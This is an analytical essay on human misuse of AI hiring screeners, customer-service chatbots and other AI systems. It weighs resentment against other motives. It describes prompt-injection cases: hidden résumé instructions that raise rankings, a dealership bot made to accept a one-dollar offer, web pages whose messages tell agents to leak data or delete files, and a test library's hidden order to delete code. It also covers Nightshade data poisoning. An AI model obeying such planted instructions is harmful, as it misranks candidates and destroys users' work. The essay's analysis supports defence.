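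Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern in job titles to competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive ones. Both explanations are about personal gain, but nobody asked the applicants why they did it. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, pointed out that some may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. Any who did weren't trying to trick anybody, so their résumés don't count as adversarial use.

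### From 1% to 41%

Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,200 American job seekers and reported in a press release, *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), that 41% admitted to using "prompt injections", which it explains as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters. Of the others, 52% said they were considering it. But Greenhouse also estimated, according to The Star, that only 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup gave The New York Times a figure between 1% and 41%, in a report that The Star reprinted.

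| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text judged to be manipulation, 2019–2025 | About 1% |
| Greenhouse's own estimate | Résumés containing a trick, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés scanned with AI and found to contain hidden text | About 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | Job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

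Part of the gap arises because the survey counted people and the scans counted résumés. Someone who hid text in one application out of fifty would be counted in the survey, but only one of their fifty résumés would be counted in a scan. This can't explain most of the difference, though. Suppose that 41% of applicants use hidden text and apply for as many jobs as everyone else. For only 1% of résumés to contain it, they would have to use it in about one application in forty. People who take the trouble to hide text in a résumé would surely send it more often.

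More likely, many respondents misunderstood the question. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection might think it means copying keywords from a job advertisement or asking ChatGPT to improve a cover letter. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 3,290 candidates, 39% said they had used AI when applying, most often to write their résumés and cover letters. Gartner also asked 3,000 candidates about impersonation in interviews, which is harder to misunderstand, and 6% admitted to posing as someone else or having someone pose as them.

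Broad definitions also inflate the figures in surveys of dishonesty in general. GCheck's *93% of Job Seekers Lie During the Hiring Process* (2026) counts any embellishment at any stage of hiring. Resume.io surveyed 600 American workers, and 21.5% said they had lied on a résumé in the past year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey*. GCheck sells background checks, so it profits when employers fear dishonest applicants. Greenhouse has a similar interest, because it promises to show employers "who is real".

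ManpowerGroup's 10% is harder to explain, because it also comes from scanning files. The firm may count accidental formatting that Zhang and colleagues excluded. But their rules for spotting invisible text flagged only about 2% of résumés before the language model removed the harmless cases, so a looser definition could double their figure but not multiply it by ten. ManpowerGroup's applicants may hide text more often. An employer planning its defences should expect between 1% and 10% of applicants to send manipulated résumés, not 41%.

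### Applicants' motives

Hidden skills help an applicant only if the screener reads them and ranks the résumé higher. Someone who wanted to hurt the employer would do better to flood it with fake applications. Resentment of AI also can't explain the hidden skills that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés from as early as 2019, when applicants were trying to get past ordinary keyword searches.

Applicants describe results that would tempt even people with no grievance. A psychology graduate told The New York Times that about 60 applications with an ordinary résumé had led to one interview. After adding hidden prompts, the graduate got six interviews from about 30 applications, and then a job. The season or the choice of vacancies may have helped, but such stories give other applicants a strong reason to try the trick. Oliver thought there was "nothing wrong" with it. Applicants who already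 feel no guilt about the trick become little more willing to use it when they stop seeing the employer as legitimate.

Other applicants do feel guilty and use unfairness to justify themselves. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed discussions of recorded AI interviews on 11 Reddit forums and interviewed 17 people who had taken one. Some Reddit users had chatbots write their answers, and some used AI voices to deliver them. They justified this by citing the high stakes, perceived unfairness, or a belief that the system was already biased.

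One interviewee, who had never cheated this way, said doing so could be about "surviving a system that already feels stacked against you." The same person said of AI interviews, "You learn the rules, then play to win." One person can have both a grievance and an ordinary wish to win, and neither remark shows which would matter more if this interviewee were tempted to cheat.

The forum with more complaints had less discussion of tactics. On r/antiwork, a forum critical of employers, 44% of the material concerned disrespect and 11% concerned strategic self-presentation, which includes deception. On r/interviews, where people swap advice, 23% concerned disrespect and 38% concerned strategic self-presentation. The angriest applicants may not be the ones who cheat most, but this evidence is weak because the forums have different purposes and a larger share for one topic leaves less for the others.

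People who believe a screener is biased can also respond honestly. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers who suspected that AI put them at a disadvantage and so tailored their résumés and cover letters to suit it. One used a word-cloud generator to find the most frequent terms in a job description. Adding such keywords isn't manipulation if they are true and visible, because the employer still gets accurate information.

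### Whether applicants think AI hiring is fair

Job applicants report little trust in AI hiring. Only 8% of American job seekers surveyed by Greenhouse believed AI made hiring fairer, and 26% of candidates surveyed by Gartner trusted it to evaluate them fairly.

Applicants given a choice seem less hostile. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. According to Fortune (2025), 78% of those with a choice picked the AI. Most of these applicants evidently didn't object to AI interviews as such. But the company had not imposed AI on them, so their preference is weak evidence of how applicants feel when they have no alternative.

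*Robots are judging me*, a review of academic studies of fairness, concludes that people's overall judgments of algorithms are mixed. It also concludes that people rate algorithms below humans on some aspects of procedure, particularly the chance to show what they can do or to influence the evaluator.

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 people to imagine that either an AI or a human had turned them down for a job. In both cases, an explanation for the rejection made the outcome and the process seem fairer. Tyler's theory of procedural justice would predict this, as well as better behaviour, which the study didn't measure.

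### Faking for an AI evaluator

In *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) found that people reported less deception in a mock interview when they expected software, rather than a person, to evaluate their answers. They had 124 people, mostly German students, record answers, and told half of them that software would do the evaluation. Those participants felt they had fewer opportunities to perform, so they should have reported more deception if perceived unfairness makes people fake. They also gave shorter answers, which gave them less opportunity to deceive.

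*Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, a field study of 144 pairs of interviewees and assessors, similarly found that interviewees did less "extensive image creation" when AI helped with the assessment. The term roughly means inventing a better version of oneself.

*Interviewing with AI?*, a later University of Georgia study of several hundred online job seekers, found that people exaggerated considerably more when they expected an AI to evaluate their recorded interviews. Analysis of the videos confirmed their self-reports. When asked whether exaggerating was ethical, they said it was necessary to do well in an unpredictable environment.

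The researchers then told one group what the AI would look for, including facial expressions and keywords, and which qualities it would rate. This group was as honest as people who expected a human evaluator. The explanation reduced gaming, although employers often fear that explaining a screener will teach applicants how to game it.

The explanation gave applicants facts about how the system worked, so they may have stopped trying everything they could think of because they no longer had to guess. It seems less likely to have worked by making the AI appear legitimate, since it didn't give the employer's reasons for using it.

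They may also have thought that exaggerating was safer with an AI. The AI in the study scored people who exaggerated as highly as people who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) found that people were more inclined to fake for an AI interviewer, and that this depended partly on how well they thought AI and humans could detect faking. The perceived chance of getting caught affects applicants whether or not they are resentful.

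Applicants also change how they present themselves without lying. Harvard Business Review (2026) reports research on more than 13,000 participants, who emphasised their analytical strengths and played down empathy and creativity when they thought an algorithm was judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* explains that people adapt when they believe they know what an assessor wants, so applicants don't need a grievance to behave this way.

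The closest evidence for an emotional motive concerns envy. *Green by Comparison* (Dineen, Duffy and colleagues, 2017) studied unemployed job seekers and graduate students. Those who envied other job seekers committed more résumé fraud, and according to Purdue University's *Study*, the effect was greater when the job market was strong. Need alone would predict more fraud in a weak market, so envy seems to contribute as well. But the study examined envy of other applicants, not attitudes toward AI or an employer's right to use it.

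None of these studies reports a test of whether believing AI hiring is unfair makes applicants fake more. The only direct support comes from applicants' explanations of their own conduct, and they have an obvious reason to blame the employer.

### Who pays when the trick works

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulating résumés changes how language models rank them. They gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 a job description for an IT support specialist and ten invented résumés to rank. To some résumés they added a short line that either praised the candidate or told the model to prefer them.

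When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé contained added text, DeepSeek moved that résumé up by about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini moved it up by 2.4 places if the text was an instruction, but only 0.6 if the text was praise. The benefit shrank as more résumés contained such text, and with DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80% did.

Some of that decline occurs because cheats increasingly compete with one another as they become more common. Among ten equal candidates, a single cheat can gain at most 4.5 places on average, while eight cheats can gain at most one place each. But success rates also fell towards zero, so the text itself seems to have stopped working. At the 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, cheats are still rare enough to get nearly the full benefit.

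Cheating on a job application is aimed at the employer, but it also harms honest applicants, because someone else loses every place that a cheat gains. If one cheat reaches the top of ten equal candidates, the others each drop by half a place on average. If three cheats take the top three places, the honest candidates each drop by 1.5 places on average, which could easily lose someone an interview.

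The employer loses most when the trick promotes a weaker candidate. Baxi and colleagues also had the models rank a pool of candidates, some with five years of experience and some with ten. When one of the less experienced candidates added an instruction, DeepSeek moved that candidate up by an average of 6.5 places, and GPT-4o-mini by 2.6.

These results are a poor guide to how often the trick works in practice. Employers can now buy newer models than these two, and Baxi and colleagues tested only one job. Their hidden text also consisted of praise and instructions, while most real applicants who use hidden text list qualifications in it.

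*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested something closer to that by packing finance terms into the résumé of someone without relevant experience. One version of Grok scored the résumé 92 out of 100, compared with 15 without the terms. A version of ChatGPT identified it as a satirical or incoherent attempt to imitate finance experience. How much an applicant gains from keywords therefore depends heavily on which model the employer uses, which the applicant rarely knows.

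### Countermeasures and distrust

Some recruiters reject anyone who hides text. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, told The New York Times that this happens almost every week. Rejection may deter cheats, but an automatic rule would punish some innocent people. With a detector as accurate as the one Zhang and colleagues used, about one in seven flagged applicants would be rejected because of something like a watermark. Others would be rejected because of a template they had downloaded in good faith. These applicants could reasonably call the process unfair.

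Warning applicants not to fake may not work. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* tested several ways to prevent faking in interviews, including warnings that algorithms would look for signs of lying. None of them reduced faking or the intention to fake, and the warnings gave applicants a worse impression of the process.

Extra stages can also drive away honest applicants. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology* found that adding a recorded audio or video interview deterred 44% to 53% of applicants from continuing, compared with 9% for a live video call. If only about 1% of applicants hide text in their applications, nearly everyone who leaves will be honest.

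Some checks on applicants need not cause distrust. In Greenhouse's survey, 39% of American hiring managers were holding more in-person interviews to confirm that candidates were genuine. These interviews take up applicants' time, but they also provide the human attention many applicants want.

The fairest response to hidden text is probably to have the screener read only what a person can see. Hidden skills and commands would achieve nothing, and the employer wouldn't need to accuse anyone. Applicants could still lie in visible text, but a human reader could question those lies. Employers who told applicants about the change would also learn something about their motives, because anyone who still hid text could not expect to gain from it.

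## Customer-service chatbots, deception and abuse

People misuse customer-service chatbots in several unrelated ways. Some customers only want to get past the bot to a member of staff. Others insult it because they are angry, and others lie to it for a refund or use it to get something the company never meant to give away.

Repeatedly typing "agent" is at most a workaround, because the customer is openly asking for a person. A customer who falsely claims to be closing an account to reach the staff who handle such cases is gaming the bot. Lying for a refund is always adversarial use, but insults alone are not, since a rude customer may still want the bot to work.

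Researchers have studied lying the most, and several experiments suggest that people lie more readily to a machine than to a person, even when they have no grievance. A company that replaces its staff with a bot may therefore get more fraud even from customers who don't mind the change. This tendency is the most serious alternative to resentment as an explanation of adversarial use.

### Customers with no way to reach a person

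Machiel Reinders, Pratibha Dabholkar and Ruud Frambach published an influential study of forced self-service in 2008, long before conversational chatbots. Customers who had to use a self-service technology thought worse of it and of the company than customers who had a choice, and this affected how they intended to behave towards the company. Offering an employee as a fallback offset these negative effects. Customers with more experience of self-service minded less.

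Reactance could explain why forced use put customers off, because the company had taken away an option. The effect of having an employee as a fallback is harder to interpret. The employee restores some of the customer's freedom but also helps people who can't work the machine, and they may have wanted the help more than the freedom. The study also didn't test whether forced customers cheat. Many unhappy customers can avoid the machine by going elsewhere instead.

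In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but a better chatbot doesn't remove that worry if the company still hides its phone number.

Customers may also object on behalf of the staff. *Replaced by a Robot* (McLeay, Osburg and colleagues, 2020) warns that companies using robots to assist or replace employees may struggle to convince a distrustful public that they are ethical. A customer who thinks a company sacked its call-centre staff to save money has a complaint about legitimacy even if the bot answers perfectly.

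### Who customers are angry with

Customers may be angry at the company that installed a chatbot rather than at the chatbot itself. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which sexist hiring decisions made people less angry when they came from an algorithm than from a human expert. If the same is true of bad service, customers may be less angry at a bot than at an employee who gives the same unhelpful answer.

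Abuse can still affect other people. *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025) reports on research led by Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University ERICA in South Korea. Customers who saw someone mistreat a service robot might come to see such behaviour as normal, or might sympathise with the robot. Gong warned that disrespect for robots could spread to human staff. These effects are less likely with chatbots, because other customers seldom see the conversation unless someone posts it online.

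### Lying to a form or a recording

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that people cheat machines more than they cheat other people. In 2013 and 2014, the researchers had 468 students in Zurich toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs, about $2, so a student who lied about every losing toss could earn 20 francs. Nobody else saw the coin, and the researchers promised not to ask questions about the results.

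Honest students would win about half their tosses. If a group reports winning a share *r* of its tosses, its estimated cheating rate, meaning the share of losing tosses it reported as wins, is 2*r* − 1. A group that reports 62% wins has an estimated cheating rate of 24%.

| How students reported | To a person or a machine | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skype call to an experimenter | Person | 7.6% |
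| Skype text chat with an experimenter | Person | 11.8% |
| Skype call answered by recorded messages | Machine | 20.2% |
| Online form | Machine | 23.4% |

Comparing the two kinds of call is especially useful because the students spoke their answers in both, and the only difference was whether a person was present. The researchers ran the ordinary call and the online form in both years and got almost the same results.

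Resentment is a poor explanation for the difference. The students hadn't chosen how to report, but they were paid volunteers who lost nothing by filling in a form. Fear of punishment doesn't explain it either, because the researchers could not prove that any individual had lied, and students who disliked taking risks did not cheat significantly less.

An article from the University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, quotes Cohn as writing that 9% cheated when talking to a person and 22% when reporting to a bot. These figures match the shares of losing tosses that students misreported, though they are easy to misread as shares of students. A few students who lied about many tosses could account for much of either figure.

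The "machines" were also far simpler than current chatbots. Unlike a recording, a chatbot could point out how unlikely nine wins out of ten is, but it is unclear whether this would embarrass anyone.

### Guilt and embarrassment

Maréchal and colleagues think people care less about their image when no person is listening. Ten wins out of ten looks suspicious, and students were much more willing to report results like that to a machine. Chance alone would give 5.5% of students at least eight wins. Among those who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Both groups were about equally likely to claim six or seven wins, which looks believable.

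This pattern fits embarrassment, but weaker guilt could also produce it. If a machine makes everyone a little less honest, some students who would have told a person the truth will add a win or two, and some who would have added a win or two will claim nearly all ten. The number of students who exaggerate slightly could then stay the same.

*AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which people were more inclined to behave unethically towards AI and robots than towards humans because they expected to feel less guilty. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including a belief that machines are worse at detecting lies. *Humanize your AI to reduce fraud*, a marketing summary of this research by Science Says, reports that people were 34.7% more likely to act unethically with AI but only 10.6%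 more likely to give a false reason for returning goods. It gives no method for calculating these percentages, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much fraud a chatbot would cause.

Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, also found that people felt less guilt towards machines. Across three studies, people were less willing to report a billing error to an AI checkout or an ordinary self-checkout machine than to a human cashier. The less humanlike they considered the machine, the less willing they were.

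People may also lie more when they are unsure how their claims will be checked. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) let people overstate results that either a human or a machine might verify. They lied about equally to both when they knew the rules for checking, but overstated their results more to the machine when the rules were vague. A company could therefore reduce cheating by explaining its checks, even if that didn't improve customers' opinion of it. Job seekers similarly exaggerated less once they knew what an AI interviewer would assess.

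None of these explanations requires a grievance. In the decision rule introduced earlier, dealing with a machine would lower *m*, the moral reluctance to cheat, so some people would start cheating without thinking any worse of the company. When *m* is already low, legitimacy can't change it much. If resentment has a large effect on how people treat bots, most of that effect must therefore come from the satisfaction of hitting back.

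### Weaker results for shop chatbots

Experiments closer to ordinary customer service give less convincing results. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, asked 128 people in Britain to imagine buying a laptop with help from an online chat. The agent mistakenly gave them a 30% discount instead of 10%, which left them £200 better off. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to keep the money averaged 5.41 when the agent was a chatbot and 4.74 when it was an employee called Alex. They were less worried about making a bad impression on the chatbot, and this accounted for the difference.

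However, Alex differed from the chatbot in more than being human. In the scenario, Alex replied personally and apologised for the inconvenience, while the chatbot followed "its automated protocol". People may have been more honest with Alex because Alex treated them better.

In a later experiment with 196 people, the difference shrank to 4.94 against 4.46 and was not quite statistically significant. When participants simply had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, the type of agent made no significant difference. Another experiment, with 241 people, found a significant difference, but its published figures include an average of 6.56 with a standard deviation of 2.53, which is impossible on a seven-point scale because answers averaging that close to the top can't be so spread out.

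Two of the same researchers, Rohden and Espartel, had already obtained mixed results with a different story in *Understanding the impact of technology interaction on dysfunctional consumer behavior* (2025). Participants read about Sam, whose airline had lost a suitcase worth about 500 euros and did not ask for proof of its value. In the first experiment, 94 people thought Sam should claim more from a chatbot than from an employee (807 euros against 726 on average). The second, with 178 people, found no significant difference (983 against 934).

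The pilot study in the 2026 article has the same sample size and averages as the earlier experiment, though the article gives the maximum claim as 1,500 rather than 1,000. The article doesn't include the unsuccessful second experiment among its studies, so anyone who reads only this article would get too favourable an impression of how consistently the effect appears.

Espartel and colleagues also asked participants whether they avoided AI whenever possible. In both later laptop experiments, those who did were not significantly more or less willing to keep the money. This is some evidence that disliking AI doesn't make people cheat. But the analysis included people who dealt with Alex, which would dilute any effect confined to the chatbot. The question was also about avoiding AI, and someone who happily uses ChatGPT may still resent a shop that offers no human help.

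Inflating a claim for lost luggage is adversarial use, but keeping an accidental discount isn't, because the customer did nothing to cause the mistake. The Zurich experiment remains the best evidence that dealing with a machine encourages deception, because students who cheated had to tell an active lie and earned real money from it.

### Making bots seem more human

If people cheat chatbots because the bots don't seem human, companies might reduce cheating by giving the bots names and friendly manners. Kim and colleagues found that humanlike features reduced unethical behaviour. In the Zurich study, however, a recorded human voice made no significant difference to cheating. Perhaps a bot has to respond like a person as well as sound like one.

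How customers see the bot's role may also matter. In one field study and four experiments with imagined scenarios, *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* found that people behaved worse towards an AI agent in a servant role than towards one in a partner role. It attributed the difference to moral disengagement. Espartel and colleagues found no sign that moral disengagement explains why people behave worse towards AI than towards humans, but both findings could be right because they concern different comparisons.

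Companies may also be tempted to hide that an agent is a bot. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which customers were more willing to cheat when the company told them they were dealing with AI. But customers who learn that a company hid its chatbot consider the company less ethical than one that disclosed it. Concealment might therefore reduce casual cheating until customers find out, and then give them a real grievance.

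### Customers whom a bot has wronged

People can become more willing to cheat when they feel that an AI has wronged them. Sun and colleagues ran four experiments with people recruited through an online research platform. They asked one group to imagine that a company's AI agent had discriminated against them, then gave them a chance to benefit dishonestly. The other group got the same chance without the discrimination.

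The table compares the results with those of the two experiments by Espartel and colleagues that have usable figures. All scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more willingness to act dishonestly.

| Experiment | Opportunity | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espartel and colleagues, first | Keep a mistaken discount | Chatbot 5.41, employee 4.74 | 0.67 |
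| Espartel and colleagues, third | Keep a mistaken discount | Chatbot 4.94, employee 4.46 | 0.48 |
| Sun and colleagues, first | Stay silent about a restaurant bill that is too low | Discrimination 3.46, none 2.28 | 1.18 |
| Sun and colleagues, second | Benefit from a hotel's mistake | Discrimination 3.38, none 2.61 | 0.77 |
| Sun and colleagues, third | Use an expired coupon | Discrimination 3.21, none 1.71 | 1.50 |
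| Sun and colleagues, fourth | Actively cheat, as in the third | Discrimination 3.83, none 2.41 | 1.42 |

The discrimination increased willingness to cheat more than replacing Alex with a chatbot did. The differences were largest for active cheating, which counts as gaming. This supports the argument's second premise, that a sense of illegitimacy makes people more likely to subvert a system.

The comparison is only rough, because the two sets of experiments used different people and different stories. Discrimination is also a much worse grievance than having to use a chatbot. Participants may have seen cheating as compensation for unfair treatment rather than as revenge. And reading about an injustice immediately before a question about retaliation may have led them to guess what answer the researchers expected.

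People who believed in returning bad treatment reacted more strongly to the discrimination, which looks like revenge. Sun and colleagues nevertheless concluded that weaker guilt, not anger, explained the cheating. Their evidence against anger is unconvincing because, by their description of the third experiment, only the group that read about discrimination rated its anger. Without ratings from the other group, they could not properly test whether a difference in anger explained the difference in cheating.

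None of the four experiments included a human who discriminated in the same way, and that comparison may matter. According to Sun and colleagues, Liu and others found that customers who felt included were more willing to cheat an AI agent than a human one, but customers whom the service had excluded were more willing to cheat the human. Perhaps people blame a human more for leaving them out. If so, a grievance can reverse the usual tendency to cheat machines more than people, and a company can't predict how resentful customers will behave by adding the effect of the grievance to the effect of dealing with an AI.

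### Testing choice and machines together

An experiment can separate resentment of an imposed bot from the ease of lying to a machine only if it varies both whether people have a choice and whether they deal with a machine. Espartel and colleagues list eight earlier studies of AI and dishonest customers, none of which varied whether people had a choice. Liu's study of exclusion by a service came closest, but being excluded is different from being forced to use a bot.

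Maréchal and colleagues did offer a choice in a second experiment, with 380 new students. Each student reported ten coin tosses on an online form, then chose whether to report another ten by form or by calling a person. About half chose each. The chance of choosing the form rose by about 4 percentage points for every extra win a student had claimed in the first round, which suggests that people who intend to cheat prefer to report to a machine.

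The researchers invited about a quarter of the students to report the second set, and 88 took part. Their reports imply cheating rates of about 19% by call and 32% by form, both higher than in the first experiment, where nobody had a choice. If students had cheated because they resented having a form imposed on them, choice should have reduced cheating. But the comparison can't show whether resentment played a part because, as the researchers note, honest students may have been more likely to drop out and practice may make people cheat more.

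Because cheats prefer dealing with machines, the customers who choose a company's bot would include more cheats than the customers who have to use it. A company that compared the two groups could wrongly conclude that having a choice makes people dishonest. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could use this preference to decide whom to audit. This would be crude, because about half the students chose the form and many of them were presumably honest. A company that steered people to its bot and then treated them as suspects would also give them good reason to resent it.

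A better experiment would ask all customers whether they prefer a bot or a person, then randomly assign them to one or the other. For each preference, the researcher would measure how much more customers cheat with a bot than with a person. This increase should be similar for both preferences if lying to machines is simply easier, but larger among those who wanted a person if resentment matters. The researcher would also need to ask whether customers thought they could fool the bot, since those who wanted a person might have a lower opinion of its abilities.

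### Pranks, complaints and free code

The best-known cases of chatbot misuse involve mixed motives. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. The bot couldn't find the parcel or give him a way to reach a person. Beauchamp then got it to swear and write a poem about how useless it was, and posted the results online. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

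Frustration probably played a part, because Beauchamp was a genuine customer who started provoking the bot after it failed to help. The poem was also funny and did nothing to recover the parcel. Whether this was sabotage depends on whether Beauchamp wanted to damage DPD's reputation or mainly to complain and amuse people. Complaining that the bot couldn't help would be honest criticism, but getting it to swear created a new failure.

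Amusement is a better explanation than revenge for what happened at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, in December 2023. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each offer legally binding. Bakke then offered one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. The dealership had not wronged Bakke, who did not get the car and could hardly have expected to.

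Before that, the software engineer Chris White had noticed that the same bot ran on ChatGPT and got it to write a program in Python. People who use a shop's bot for free coding help save very little, because they could get similar help free from a general chatbot. Many are probably curious about what the bot will do. They look like opportunists because the company pays for the computing, but someone who runs a business on a shop's bot to avoid paying for AI would be a clearer case.

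These cases can't show how common each motive is. Pranksters publish their screenshots, while people who get refunds by lying have reason to keep quiet. Angry customers may fall between the two, because they want others to know how badly the company treated them.

A company could learn more from its own records. When staff are busy, some customers who ask for a person have to stay with the bot, largely by chance. The company could compare their later refund claims with those of customers who asked at quieter times, checking a random sample from each group for false claims. It would have to leave out days when a breakdown or a lost shipment made customers angry, and compare only claims made through the same channel. More false claims from customers who had failed to reach a person would then suggest resentment.

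## Sabotage by people who are not users

Some people attack AI systems they never use. The developer may have copied their work, the owner may compete with them for income, or the system may drive or film on their street. Few of them gain much from the attack, so the main alternative to resentment as an explanation is that they do it for fun. Some, however, have more to gain than first appears.

### Web pages with messages for AI

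Website owners can put instructions for AI agents on their pages, much as some applicants hide text in résumés. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages.

Google first searched for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its language model Gemini to classify each passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results. A phrase search alone would not have been enough, because most of the matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. The table lists the kinds of injection that remained, with their most likely motives.

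| Kind of injection | What it tells an AI agent to do | Likely motive | Adversarial use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | Change its tone of voice | Fun | Yes, but mostly harmless |
| Guidance | Add useful context to a summary | Helping readers | No |
| Promotion | Recommend one business over others | Gain | Yes, gaming |
| Deterrence | Stay away, or open a page that never finishes loading | Keeping AI off the site | Only the endless page |
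| Data theft | Send private data to somebody | Gain or experiment | Yes |
| Destruction | Delete the files on the user's computer | Experiment, prank or hostility | Yes, sabotage |

Some of the pranks, deterrence and destruction could be protest, but Google gave no figures for how common each kind was. Its researchers thought most people behind the destructive messages were experimenting or joking. The endless page could also have a practical motive rather than resentment, since AI crawlers use up a site's bandwidth and AI summaries can draw readers away.

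Google reported that malicious injections, meaning data theft and destruction, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no starting number, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It expects more attacks because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work, reasons unrelated to public anger.

The scan may also have missed the angriest site owners. Common Crawl skips sites that opt out of crawling, and people who object to AI reading their work are especially likely to opt out. The archive is public, so other researchers could repeat the search and check whether the pages with destructive messages also contain complaints about AI.

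### A hostile message in a software release

Johannes Link's motives are much clearer. He maintains jqwik, a free library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026 he released a version that printed a message telling AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that the message vanished from the screen of anyone watching the tests run but stayed in the logs that agents read. Nothing would be deleted unless an agent obeyed the message, though Gizmodo's *Dev Says He’s Getting Threats After Leaving a Booby Trap* wrongly reported that jqwik itself would delete projects.

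Link had already argued in public that generative AI does more harm than good. According to TechSpot, his reasons included its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and the unsettled ownership of the work it is trained on. He didn't want coding agents to use jqwik at all. He probably acted out of conviction, since the message risked his reputation and could not make him money.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, found the message two days after the release and complained. He accepted that Link was entitled to oppose AI, but pointed out that an agent "has no interests of its own" and that a person would lose the work it deleted. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, said the message "just seems mean", because it was hidden and would also have removed tests that users had written.

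The message seems to have done little or no damage. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, noticed it on the first test run and refused to act on it. Link disclosed the message in the release notes, and said he was getting threats and would not comment further before consulting a lawyer. The next version included a clause forbidding use by AI agents. It also told them not to use jqwik and to ignore its test results, but this instruction was no longer hidden unless a user chose to hide it.

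Link dropped the order to delete files, which suggests that he cared more about keeping agents away than about hurting the people who ran them, though he may also have feared a lawsuit. The new message is still adversarial use, because an agent that ignores test results can't do its job properly. But an open ban gives users a fair chance to choose another library.

The case also shows why the number of resentful people can understate the risk. One maintainer can do more damage than thousands of angry applicants because the maintainer's next update reaches every project that installs it, whereas most people who dislike AI can reach only the systems they encounter.

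### Pictures that spoil a model

Artists can act against AI developers with tools that others built for them. Researchers at the University of Chicago released two free programs, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in 2024, that alter a picture in ways people hardly notice. Glaze makes it harder for a model to imitate the artist's style. Nightshade goes further by corrupting the material a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. A model trained on enough pictures treated with Nightshade learns to draw some things wrongly.

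Glaze is mainly self-defence, while Nightshade fits the definition of sabotage. Its makers said they wanted to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that developers would rather pay for licences. Artists as a group could gain from this, but a single artist can expect very little, because one portfolio hardly affects a model trained on billions of pictures. Anyone who uses Nightshade alone is probably making a point or hoping that others will join in.

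Nightshade is also better targeted than Link's first message. It affects developers who take the pictures and people who use their models, while Link's message threatened programmers who might never have heard of his objections.

### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

People also attack AI systems in the street. In late March 2026, people in Philadelphia kicked an Uber Eats delivery robot until it fell over, then put it back on its wheels, according to Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas*. Avride, which makes the robot, said that when robots first arrive in an area, people often test how they react. Avride would rather blame curiosity than resentment, but it was probably right here, because anyone determined to stop the deliveries would have left the robot on its side.

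Philadelphia also has an older example of someone destroying a robot without an obvious grievance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands with the help of strangers. Its trip across the United States ended in 2015 when somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head. HitchBOT had not taken anyone's job and could not be used for surveillance. Some damage to commercial robots must also come from people who simply enjoy destroying things.

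Chicago has better records of how residents respond to robots they dislike. A petition against sidewalk robots there drew more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 reports of incidents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). City records described by the Chicago Tribune (2026) include one robot recovered from a canal and three that somebody flipped over, one of them during a delivery. Many attacks probably go unreported, but the petition has about a thousand signatures for each robot in those records, so most people who object seem to complain rather than attack.

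Some people physically block robots. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a retired professor who peacefully blocked a delivery robot in protest at the fleet in her neighbourhood and was willing to risk arrest. She had nothing to gain, and this kind of protest is little fun. Blocking a delivery is technically adversarial use, but she did it openly and broke nothing, unlike the villagers in Scott's study who sabotaged harvesters in secret.

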